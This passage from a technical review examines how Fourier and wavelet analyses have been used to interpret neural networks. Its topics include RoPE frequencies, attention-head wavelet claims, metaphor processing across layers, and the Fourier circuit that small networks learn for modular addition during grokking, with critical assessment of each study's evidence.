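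To estimate how much each frequency matters, they measured the lengths of the query and key pairs, averaged over ten quotations from Shakespeare. The product of the two lengths is the most that a pair can add to an attention score. In every layer, the low-frequency pairs were by far the longest, and the high frequencies stood out only in some heads, mainly in the first and last layers. The value vectors, which carry the content that attention passes on and which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern. This comparison suggests that the pattern is a response to the rotation and not a general property of the model's vectors.

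The heads with strong high frequencies attend by position alone. One in the first layer always attends to the previous token. Such a head can be built by giving all tokens the same key and rotating the query back by one step. At 1 radian per token, the wave then contributes cos(0) = 1 to the attention score for the previous token and cos(1) = 0.54 for the tokens on either side of it. At the lowest frequency, the three contributions differ by less than one part in a hundred million. The head has to combine several fast waves, because the contribution of a single one rises back to 0.96 six tokens further away. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head without any position encoding can't form this previous-token pattern.

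Low-frequency components barely change with distance, so a head can use them to match tokens by content. One head in Gemma combines both uses. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it, apparently using the high frequencies. Otherwise it attends to the marker at the start of the text and seems to use a low-frequency band to do so. Over very long texts, even the low-frequency components rotate far enough to disturb such matches. Barbero and colleagues think this is why Meta raised $\theta$ to 500,000 in its Llama 3 models.

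To test their account, they trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with some of the pairs left unrotated. The table gives the models' perplexity on two datasets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Pairs that RoPE rotates | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
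| Only the fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

The slowest rotations are clearly unnecessary at this text length of 8,000 tokens. Removing them may even help, but the gain is 0.5% on one dataset and 0.01% on the other, and only repeated training runs could show that such small gaps are real. More surprisingly, the fast rotations alone provide 83% of RoPE's benefit on Wiki, yet removing them does no harm there, even though the fastest remaining wave has a period of 63 tokens. Gemma 7B may well use its highest frequencies to find the previous token, but a model trained without them seems to do this another way. A more direct test would be to remove the high frequencies from the trained Gemma 7B's positional heads and check whether those heads still attend to the previous token.

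### Do attention heads behave like wavelets?

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2024) argue in *Beyond Position* that RoPE can't represent fine and coarse positions equally well, and that attention heads compensate by specialising in different scales, as wavelets do. They ran seven models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Pythia and Mistral families, on 500 sequences from Wikipedia. They treated each head's attention weights along the text as a signal and applied a DFT and a wavelet transform to it.

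The axis is properly ordered and the sequences are long enough, but most of the measures would give similar results for signals that have nothing to do with learning:

- **Reconstruction.** The wavelet coefficients rebuild the attention patterns almost perfectly, with errors around one part in ten million. The wavelet transform they used is reversible, so it would rebuild random noise equally well.
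- **The position–frequency trade-off.** Heads that concentrate on few positions have broad spectra, and the correlation between the two kinds of spread ranges from −0.42 to −0.74. Ruscio and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to respect the uncertainty principle. But attention to a single token is a pulse, which has equal power at every frequency, and perfectly even attention has power only at frequency zero. No model has to learn this trade-off.
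- **Low-frequency power.** Low frequencies hold 60% to 80% of the power. Attention weights are never negative, so their strongest component is always the one at frequency zero.

At the start of training, the attention heads of Pythia 6.9B already had 77% of their power at low frequencies, and by the end this had fallen to 60%. Their "frequency selectivity", the strongest frequency's power divided by the power of all the others, fell from 0.757 to 0.454. The high starting values probably arise because an untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, which gives a tall spike at frequency zero.

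Ruscio and colleagues also shortened each sequence to half its length and scored how much the wavelet coefficients changed, with 0 meaning no change. The seven models scored 0.03 to 0.08, which the researchers interpret as the scale invariance of a wavelet system. However, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.74 during the training of Pythia 6.9B, so the patterns became less stable. They report 0.062 for the same model elsewhere in the paper, which is hard to reconcile with 0.74.

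The paper attributes the low scores to RoPE because a Llama model scored 0.038, while three models without RoPE scored higher: T5 (0.627), BERT (0.507) and GPT-2 (0.141). But these models also differ in size, training data and training task. The paper also lists GPT-2 as having no position encoding, but GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position. A fair test would train the same model with different encodings, as Barbero and colleagues did, and would include shuffled text.

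A single head's attention weights can't form a true wavelet, because they are never negative and a wavelet's positive and negative parts must cancel. They are closer to the blurring window that accompanies a wavelet transform. The weaker claim that some heads attend to nearby tokens and others to distant ones is well supported, but it doesn't require wavelets. The paper reports no intervention to test whether the models depend on this difference between heads.

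### Metaphors and the layer axis

The metaphor study by Chakrabarti and colleagues follows one word through the layers instead of following a unit along the text. They wrote 25 pairs of sentences that use the same word literally and metaphorically, such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". Their analysis has four steps:

1. Compute the update that each layer adds to the word's vector. Subtract the literal updates from the metaphorical ones, add up the differences over all layers and pairs, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $v^*$.
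2. Project the word's vector at each layer onto $v^*$, which leaves one number per layer.
3. Apply the Morlet wavelet transform to this short signal.
4. At each layer, convert the power at scale $j$ into a share $p_j$ of the total and compute the entropy $H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$.

The entropy is zero if all the power is at one scale and highest if the power is spread equally across all scales. Multiplying all the updates by a constant doesn't change the entropy, so it measures how the updates vary from layer to layer, not how large they are.

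Metaphors had higher entropy over a run of neighbouring layers in all five models, which ranged from 124 million to 20 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Medium, the run covered positions 5 to 13 of 25 (p = 0.007 after correction for the number of positions tested). The difference is small, averaging 0.017 in those layers, where the entropy lies between 2.2 and 3.1. Chakrabarti and colleagues put the effect size, which is the mean difference divided by its standard deviation across pairs, at about 0.34. It was about 0.17 for 200 pairs from a collection of ordinary English texts.

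The first of two controls compared ten pairs of literal sentences that differed in complexity, and the entropy difference averaged −0.0005. The second used ten sets such as "She is a lightning bolt", "She is a speeding bullet" and "She is very fast", and both metaphors differed from the literal sentence but not from each other. These controls are better than most in this literature, but ten items are so few that a test would detect a real difference with an effect size of 0.34 only about one time in four.

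The choice of direction is a bigger problem. A word's updates add up to its final vector minus its initial one, and the initial vectors are nearly the same within a pair, so $v^*$ is roughly the direction in which metaphorical and literal words differ at the last layer. The literal control uses this same direction, which suits metaphor but not complexity. A fairer control would compute a new direction from the literal pairs. The published surrogate tests flip the signs of the entropy differences. A better test would randomly swap the labels "literal" and "metaphorical" within pairs and recompute $v^*$ each time.

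The original direction also gave a significant effect on the 200 ordinary pairs, which were not used to choose it. This is the best evidence that the effect is not an artefact. But the effect then appeared at positions 0 to 4, outside the original range, and moved to positions 5 to 10 only after Chakrabarti and colleagues recomputed the direction from the new pairs. This shift and the small number of layers make the location of the effect doubtful. The researchers leave interventions to future work, and suggest suppressing individual scales to test whether the model needs them to process metaphors.

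### Generation as a brain recording

Generating text gives a longer signal, with one sample per new token. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, recorded 128 coordinates from four blocks of GPT-2 Medium while it generated 256 tokens, and analysed them as neuroscientists analyse electrode recordings. They ran 15 trials in each of five conditions: reasoning prompts, prompts that asked for repetition, reasoning prompts with very random sampling, and reasoning prompts with each of two kinds of damage to the model.

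They filtered each signal to 0.05–0.15 cycles per token, which means periods of about 7 to 20 tokens, and estimated its phase $\theta_c(t)$ at every token. They then computed

$$R(t)=\Big|\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{i\theta_c(t)}\Big|,$$

which is 1 when all $C$ signals are in phase and close to 0 when their phases are scattered. The standard deviation of $R(t)$ over time is their measure of "metastability", or how much the coordination comes and goes. They combined it with a measure of how long fluctuations persist, which they tuned to favour values typical of the waking human brain.

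The combined score was highest for reasoning (0.41), lower for the damaged models (0.17 and 0.19), and negative for random sampling (−0.19) and repetition (−0.58). After correction for multiple tests, only the difference between reasoning and random sampling was significant, with an effect size of 1.82. The effect sizes for the other comparisons with reasoning were 0.90 for repetition and about 0.6 for each kind of damage. Some of the published numbers are inconsistent, since the means and standard errors for reasoning and repetition imply a t-statistic of about 7.9, but the paper gives 2.48.

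Ugail and Howard did not compare their results with surrogate data, but a simple calculation supplies a baseline. If 128 signals have independent random phases, the standard deviation of $R(t)$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4-\pi}{4\cdot128}}\approx0.041 .$$

The measured values were between 0.039 and 0.041 in all five conditions, so the coordination between these signals varied about as much as it would by chance. This is hard to see in the combined score because it rescales each component by its spread across trials, which makes very small differences look large.

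Ugail and Howard damaged blocks 20 to 23 of the model and recorded from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, which process each token before it reaches the damaged blocks. This intervention can't test the measure, because the recorded blocks were intact in every condition. Any difference between conditions must come from the prompts and the generated text. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the conditions differ in vocabulary, randomness and repetition, and that the results can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

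### A Fourier transform without an order

A transform across neurons seems to need an order that neurons don't have. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, avoid this by using a different kind of Fourier transform. They record only whether each neuron is on ($x_i=1$) or off ($x_i=-1$) and write the network's output as a sum over all subsets $S$ of the $n$ neurons:

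$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i,\qquad \hat f(S)=\frac1{2^n}\sum_{x}f(x)\prod_{i\in S}x_i .$$

A Fourier transform over subsets of neurons uses products of the neurons' on/off values instead of waves, and the size of each subset plays the role of frequency. Renumbering the neurons renames the subsets but doesn't change the coefficients.

The exclusive-or of two neurons shows why this is useful. Let the output be 1 when exactly one neuron is on, and −1 otherwise:

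| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output $f$ | $f\,x_1$ | $f\,x_2$ | $f\,x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| on | off | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| off | on | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| off | off | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **0** | **0** | **−1** |

The averages are the coefficients, so $f=-x_1x_2$. Neither neuron alone is correlated with the output, but together they determine it. By contrast, an output that is 1 when both neurons are on and $-1$ otherwise has the expansion $\tfrac12(-1+x_1+x_2+x_1x_2)$, so each neuron alone is correlated with it.

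The number of subsets doubles with each added neuron, so 20 neurons have more than a million. Reing and colleagues therefore adapt the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which uses random samples to estimate the total power of a family of subsets and discards families with little power.

Most on/off patterns never occur in real networks. Reing and colleagues set the output to zero for patterns absent from the data, which can create misleading coefficients. For example, if exactly one of the two neurons above is always on, the output is always 1, but the pair gets a coefficient of −½ because $x_1x_2$ is always −1. Their method rejects a neuron if, on the observed data, it is redundant with the neurons already in the subset. In a synthetic test with four relevant inputs and 96 random ones, the method estimated the inputs' importance more accurately than the attribution methods they compared it with.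 Its error rose from 0.04 with 1,000 samples to 0.19 with 50.

Reducing each activation to on or off also loses information. Reing and colleagues point out that in all their experiments, each on/off pattern corresponded to a single vector of activations. But in a layer with hundreds of neurons, this is likely to happen because no two inputs produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that the strengths of the activations are unimportant.

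They intervened on RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, which they used to classify emotions. The method found sets of up to four neurons in layer 10. For 6,400 sentences, they switched off the active neurons in these sets and set the inactive ones to their average activation. This changed the classification 32.4% of the time. Without the same test on random sets of neurons, it is unclear whether that is a lot. Changing a whole set had a different effect from changing its neurons individually in only 0.96% of cases, and this is the figure that bears most directly on joint coding. In one such case, changing neuron 700 alone altered the predicted emotion, but changing neurons 436 and 744 along with it cancelled the effect.

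## 2023 to 2026: the Fourier algorithm in networks that add modulo a prime

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers 0 to 112 form a circle, and a sum that passes 112 starts again from 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A DFT needs this circular order, which comes only from the task because the input tokens have no inherent order.

Researchers took an interest in the task because of grokking, a sharp rise in accuracy on held-out examples long after training accuracy has reached 100%. Power and colleagues (2022) often saw it when they trained small transformers on several algorithmic tasks. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues tried to explain the delay by working out what such a network computes.

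Their main network is a transformer with one layer, 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. Its input is the sequence "a b =", and it outputs its answer at the equals sign. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The team trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, for 40,000 passes, and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so weights stay large only if they keep reducing the training error. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes and then rose to nearly 100%.

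### Addition as rotation

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Choose a frequency $k$ and let $w = 2\pi k/113$, so that each step from one number to the next turns the angle by $k/113$ of a full circle. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Represent $a$ by the pair $\cos(wa), \sin(wa)$, and $b$ by the pair $\cos(wb), \sin(wb)$. The embedding does this.
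2. Multiply entries of the two pairs and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$
3. Compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer $c$:
$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

The attention heads and the MLP supply the nonlinear operation that the second step needs. The third step needs only a weighted sum, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed for each possible answer $c$ and the output weights can store them.

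For example, suppose the network computes 100 + 50 with $k=14$. The number 100 rotates the angle by 1,400/113 turns, which is 12 full turns and 44/113 of another. The number 50 rotates it by six full turns and 22/113 of another. Ignoring full turns, the total is 66/113 of a turn. The number 37 gives the same angle, because it rotates by four full turns and 66/113 of another. The cosine in the third step therefore reaches its maximum of 1 at $c=37$, and because 113 is prime, no other answer gives the same angle.

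With a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the next-best answer. At frequency 14 with modulus 113, for example, an answer that is off by 8 lies 1/113 of a turn from the right one, because 8 × 14 = 112. It scores $\cos(2\pi/113)\approx 0.9985$, while the right answer scores 1, so the gap is about 0.0015. Every other frequency leaves the same gap, although a different wrong answer comes second.

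The main network adds up waves at five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which are its key frequencies. They agree at the right answer and mostly disagree elsewhere. For an answer that is off by 8, for example, the wave at frequency 35 is at −0.99. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, and its nearest rival, which is off by 16, scores

$$0.994+0.962+0.341+0.945-0.651\approx 2.59.$$

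The gap is now 2.41. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, and it keeps falling as the gap widens. The main network's test loss is $2.4\times10^{-7}$. Five equal waves would each need an amplitude of about 7 in the logits to reach that loss, while a single wave would need about 10,000, and weight decay penalises large weights.

The key frequencies are not especially low. Multiplying every number by 14 modulo 113 leaves the addition table correct but replaces the wave of frequency 1 with the wave of frequency 14. The two labellings are equivalent for a network that starts from random embeddings, so all 56 frequencies are equally good candidates. Four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned other sets of three or four key frequencies, such as 40, 44 and 53.

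### Evidence from spectra, weights and neurons

The first line of evidence is the periodic patterns throughout the network. Nanda and colleagues took the DFT of the embedding matrix along the input values and found non-negligible strength at only six of the 56 frequencies. The attention weights of one head vary with frequency 35 as $a$ and $b$ change, and one MLP neuron's activations vary with frequency 42. In a two-dimensional DFT of the logits over $a$ and $b$, only 20 of the 12,769 components are significant. These are the four products of a sine or cosine of $wa$ with a sine or cosine of $wb$, for each of the five key frequencies $w$.

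The second line of evidence comes from the matrix of weights that turns the neurons' activations into logits, which has one row for each answer and one column for each neuron. If the network carries out the third step of the algorithm, this matrix should contain just ten patterns over the answers, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ for each key frequency. Each pattern should be multiplied by a combination of neurons that computes $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$.

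Both predictions turned out to be right. The ten patterns reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. At frequency 14, the combination of neurons that multiplies $\cos(wc)$ is approximately

$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb)\approx 44.1\cos(w(a+b)).$$

The angle-addition identity requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the weights approximately satisfy this. In each of the ten combinations, the predicted wave explains 93% to 98% of the variance. As a further check, the team approximated the logits by a sum of five waves $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, fitting one amplitude for each. With only these five fitted amplitudes, the sum explains 95% of the variance in 1.4 million logits.

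A third line of evidence is that most single neurons also follow simple formulas. Of the 512 neurons, 433 have over 85% of their variance explained by a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single key frequency. Each neuron's output weights also favor its own frequency. For example, the 44 neurons for frequency 14 feed almost exclusively into the sine and cosine patterns of that frequency.

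The attention heads show how a network without an explicit multiplication step can produce the products. The share of attention that a head gives to $a$ is close to a half plus a difference of waves, and nearly all the rest goes to $b$. In simplified form, with $\cos(wa)$ and $\cos(wb)$ as the values that the head copies, the output is

$$\Big(\tfrac12+\alpha(\cos wa-\cos wb)\Big)\cos wa+\Big(\tfrac12-\alpha(\cos wa-\cos wb)\Big)\cos wb$$
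$$=\tfrac12(\cos wa+\cos wb)+\alpha(\cos wa-\cos wb)^2,$$

and the square contains the product $\cos wa\cos wb$. Two of the four heads work roughly like this. The other two have opposite attention patterns, so their variations cancel and together they copy all five frequencies from both numbers. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these two heads amplify them.

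### Evidence from ablations

For the fourth line of evidence, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the trained network's computation and measured the loss again. For comparison, guessing uniformly among the 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their quadratic approximations | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
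| Keep only the ten predicted combinations of neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any one of the other 51 did not. In the four networks with different starting weights, removing all the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it.

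The ablations are stronger evidence than the spectra because a wave can be present without being useful. The embedding has a sixth strong frequency that plays no significant part in the later computation, which its spectrum alone would not reveal. Networks trained with dropout (which switches off random neurons) instead of weight decay also learned to add, with at least 99.6% test accuracy, but the spectra of their embeddings were not sparse.

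These ablations are unusually thorough. The team could test every pair of inputs, so Zhao's caution that another component might compensate on different inputs hardly applies. The network fails when the key frequencies are removed and does slightly better when only those frequencies are kept. The improvement suggests that the remaining components are mostly noise.

Most of these changes are made late in the network, however, so they show which waves carry the answer but reveal less about how earlier layers produce those waves. Replacing the neurons tests an earlier stage, but the replacements are fitted to the neurons' own activations, so they would work just as well if the network were doing a somewhat different computation. Later researchers have proposed such alternatives, which use the same key frequencies but different intermediate steps.

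### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies of the finished network, they could look for them at earlier points in its training. They defined two measures, both of which start from the two-dimensional DFT of the logits over $a$ and $b$:

- Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the constant term and the waves $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ at the key frequencies. It shows how well the network would do with the Fourier circuit alone.
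- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It shows how well the network would do on those pairs without the circuit. A memorised table should be spread over all frequencies, so removing a few should hardly affect it.

Together the two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
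|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Flat | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During circuit formation, performance on the training pairs stays steady while the network gradually relies less on memorisation and more on the waves. Test accuracy doesn't yet reflect this shift because the memorised components still add noise to the logits of unseen pairs. When the team kept only the key frequencies partway through training, performance improved. Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised components, but the network learned to generalise long before then.

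Several experiments support the idea that weight decay contributes to grokking. The total size of the weights falls slowly during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup. In a network trained without weight decay, grokking did not occur and the excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that no Fourier circuit formed. Weaker weight decay slowed grokking.

Generalisation also depends on the amount of training data. With 60% or more of the pairs, the networks generalised at once, and with 10% or 20% they did not generalise within 40,000 passes. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a memorised table needs more weight for every additional pair, while the Fourier circuit needs the same amount however many pairs there are. Weight decay would then favour the circuit once there are enough pairs. Results for other moduli fit this idea. With a modulus of 53, which has only 2,809 pairs, networks generalised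 only after the team raised the weight decay from 1 to 5. With a modulus of 401, which has 160,801 pairs, 30% of the pairs was enough for immediate generalisation.

Restricted and excluded loss can be computed only after training, because they require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. The team also describes a version that avoids this requirement by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest. Neither version predicts when test accuracy will jump.

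### Why each neuron settles on one frequency

Weight decay explains why training would favor a solution with small weights, but not why that solution consists of waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues proved that, in a simpler network, the solution must consist of waves. Each neuron in this network has a number $u_a$ for every possible first input $a$, a number $v_b$ for every second input $b$ and a number $w_c$ for every answer $c$. Given $a$ and $b$, the neuron adds $(u_a+v_b)^2\,w_c$ to the logit of $c$.

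A network's margin is the smallest lead, over all input pairs, of the right answer's logit over the highest wrong one. Larger weights increase any positive margin, so Morwani and colleagues compared margins with the total size of the weights held fixed. An earlier theorem shows that if training penalises large weights very slightly, the best possible solution is close to one with the largest margin. Morwani and colleagues proved that, given all the pairs for modulus $p$ and at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, every largest-margin solution has a single frequency in each neuron and uses every frequency in at least one neuron. Other solutions also fit all the pairs, including some whose spectra are not sparse, but their margins are smaller.

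A short calculation shows where the waves come from. When the square is multiplied out, only the term $2u_av_b$ depends on both inputs. Averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, one neuron's contribution to the right answer's lead is therefore proportional to

$$\sum_{a,b}u_a\,v_b\,w_{a+b}=\frac1p\sum_k U[k]\,V[k]\,\overline{W[k]},$$

where $U$, $V$ and $W$ are the DFTs of the three lists, the $w_c$ average zero, and the bar reverses the sign of the phase. Each frequency contributes separately, and its contribution is a product of three amplitudes. Suppose a neuron divides the same total power equally between two frequencies. Every amplitude shrinks to 71% of its former size, so each product shrinks to 35%, and the two together reach only 71% of what one frequency would achieve. A neuron therefore does best with a single frequency. The network as a whole still needs several, because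 one frequency leaves the nearest rival too close.

The theorem describes the best solution, not the path training takes, and it assumes squared activations, training on every pair of inputs and an unusual penalty on the weights. In an experiment that met these conditions, the network approached the predicted margin. A ReLU network with an ordinary penalty and a modulus of 71 also learned single-frequency neurons. But the theorem predicts that the network will use every frequency, and the transformer of Nanda and colleagues uses five out of 56. The proof therefore explains why each neuron uses a single frequency better than why the network uses so few frequencies overall.

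#### Competition between frequencies

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed the training process. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on all the pairs for modulus 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. If a neuron's input weights form a wave with phase $\phi$, its output weights form a wave with phase $2\phi$, as the calculation above would suggest, since multiplying two waves of phase $\phi$ produces a wave in $a+b$ of phase $2\phi$. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases are spread evenly round the circle.

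The even spread matters because a single neuron gives a poor answer, biased towards certain values of $c$. Neurons with other phases have other biases, and these cancel in the sum. For squared activations, the average over all phases is

$$\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c)).$$

Adding up all the frequencies turns each cosine into a sharp peak. The logits then have a full-height peak at the right answer, $a+b$, and peaks half as high at $2a$ and $2b$. He and colleagues call the output a "flawed indicator function" (a perfect one would be 1 at the right answer and 0 everywhere else). The smaller peaks don't lead to wrong answers, because the network's answer is the number with the highest logit.

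At the start of training, every neuron's weights are random and contain all the frequencies. He and colleagues proved that the frequencies then compete inside each neuron, and that the one with the largest initial amplitude and the best-aligned phases wins. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism. The competition is so one-sided because of the products of three amplitudes, which make an amplitude grow at a rate roughly proportional to its own square when the phases are aligned. If two frequencies with aligned phases start at amplitudes of 0.11 and 0.10, the first reaches about 11 by the time the second reaches 1.

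In this account, the random starting weights determine the key frequencies, which fits the finding that networks with different starting weights have different key frequencies. This is partly because each number is input as a pulse, on for that number and off for all the others, and a pulse contains all frequencies equally. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studied an input in which some frequencies are stronger, representing each of 20 numbers by a shifted copy of one pattern made of three waves with amplitudes 10, 5 and 2.5. As its theory predicts, a network with squared activations learned these waves in separate steps, with neurons grouped by frequency and their phases spread out.

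He and colleagues also describe grokking in three stages. In the first, the frequencies still compete, but the pairs missing from the training set disturb the competition, and the network memorises the pairs it was trained on. Weight decay then removes the leftover noise and refines the waves in two further stages. This resembles the account of Nanda and colleagues, but it offers a theory of how the waves grow, whereas theirs relied on measurements taken with hindsight.

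*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that the theory of He and colleagues presupposes the Fourier basis. It investigates what in the training data makes gradient descent produce waves, and derives the dominant frequencies from statistics of the data, for a network trained with some randomly wrong labels. The objection is fair, but any list of numbers has a DFT, so writing the weights as waves assumes nothing by itself. The main thing to explain is why the frequencies hardly interact during training. When the data contain every pair, this is mostly because products of different frequencies cancel exactly in the sum over $a$ and $b$ in the calculation above. With only 30% of the pairs, they cancel approximately, and a complete theory of grokking would have to show that the cancellation is still close enough to keep the frequencies from interacting much.

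### Waves in the training updates

The key frequencies might also be visible in the changes that training makes to the weights. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, which is unrelated to the work of Xu and colleagues on the frequency principle, looked for them in two-layer transformers trained on half of the pairs for modulus 97. "Spectral" here refers to singular values. The method has four steps:

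1. Record the change in the attention weights at each of 20 consecutive training steps.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of these changes.
3. Move the trained weights slightly along one of these directions, and measure how much the network's internal vector changes for every pair $(a,b)$.
4. Average the result over all pairs with the same sum, which gives 97 numbers in a circle, and take their DFT.

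For addition, the three leading directions peaked at frequencies 26, 26 and 25, with 33%, 16% and 40% of the power. Xu compares these shares with 2.1%, the share each frequency would have if all were equally strong. That baseline is too low for a peak chosen for being the largest, because even in white noise the strongest of 48 frequencies holds about 9% of the power on average. The peaks of 33% and 40% are still well above this, but the 16% peak is less impressive, and a direction outside the leading group had a peak of 18%. The closeness of the three peak frequencies is better evidence than the size of any one peak.

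The directions would have been hard to interpret without the Fourier transform. They are spread across all the attention heads, and moving the weights along them changes the internal vectors in about 40 dimensions. The pattern appears only when the changes are arranged by the sum of the inputs. But the plotted spectra come from a single random start, after grokking, so they can't show how the network first selected the frequency. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more concentrated on single frequencies than the others.

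Xu concludes that training updates follow the same waves the finished network uses, and credits Nanda and colleagues with finding frequency 25 in networks trained on modulus 97. But the paper by Nanda and colleagues reports results for the moduli 53, 109, 113 and 401, not 97. A match between two separately trained networks would also be weak evidence, because the key frequencies depend on the starting weights. Testing Xu's conclusion requires the key frequencies of the network whose updates Xu recorded.

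A simpler result does seem solid. In all 12 runs that grokked, a measure of the gap between the second and third largest directions shrank by a factor of 15 to 110, while only one of 24 comparison runs showed a similar decline. This links grokking to a change in the geometry of the updates, whatever role the waves play.

### Recurrent networks and image generators

To test whether the algorithm depends on details of the transformer, Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on 30% of the pairs for modulus 113. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single hidden vector. The embedding, the hidden vectors and the output weights all had their power at the same six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54). The output weights had 12 important directions, two for each frequency. Projected onto these directions,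 the last hidden vector followed waves in $a+b$ with a relative error of 0.3% to 1.7%.

Removing one frequency at a time from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing them one after another had the following effect:

| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.9% (chance) |

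Nanda and colleagues found that every key frequency mattered, but they measured loss, while Rangamani measured accuracy, which falls only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one. In the example with five equal waves, removing frequency 52 shrinks the gap from 2.41 to 0.76. The right answer still has the highest logit every time, but with much less confidence. In exact arithmetic, one remaining wave would be enough, with a gap of about 0.0015. A real network's logits contain errors much larger than that, so accuracy collapses when few waves are left.

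Rangamani found the same structure, with six to eight frequencies, in networks trained on up to 70% of the pairs. The replication is strong because it includes the ablations as well as the spectra.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) studied modular addition in an image generator in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*. They used the handwritten letters A to W to stand for the numbers 0 to 22. The model, a one-layer diffusion transformer, receives images of two letters and random noise, and must turn the noise into an image of the letter for their sum modulo 23. A separate classifier reads the result. The team trained the model on 90% of the pairs, and whenever they held out $(a,b)$, they also held out $(b,a)$.

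With one fixed image per letter, the model grokked. Its attention weights and the values they multiply vary with frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. After attention, the products of waves dominate, as the angle-addition identities require. The predicted waves explained 87% to 96% of the variance along the directions that Kim and colleagues identified as encoding $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$. These figures are close to those for the original transformer, but the evidence is weaker. The model has no logits, so the team estimated the directions from its activations on images of the right answer instead of reading them from the output weights. Four frequencies out of 11 is also less striking than five out of 56, and the main experiments don't include removing a frequency.

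With 256 different images per letter, the model failed to generalise until the team added a layer, before attention, that grouped the different images of each letter. It then reached 94% accuracy on unseen pairs. At the start of denoising, its activations concentrated on a few frequencies, and this pattern faded as the image became clearer. To test what this meant, the team replaced the half-finished image with a noisy image of a wrong letter. The model could correct the letter early on, but from step 20 of 50 onwards it never did. Across several moduli and two sets of characters, the step at which correction failed was closely related to the step at which the frequency pattern broke down ($R^2=0.84$).

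Kim and colleagues conclude that the model first does arithmetic and then refines the picture. The timing fits, but the failure to correct late errors may have a simpler explanation. By then the wrong letter is plainly visible, and a denoiser is trained to finish the picture it is given. Removing the four frequencies at different steps would show whether the arithmetic circuit had stopped mattering.

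### What made the case easy

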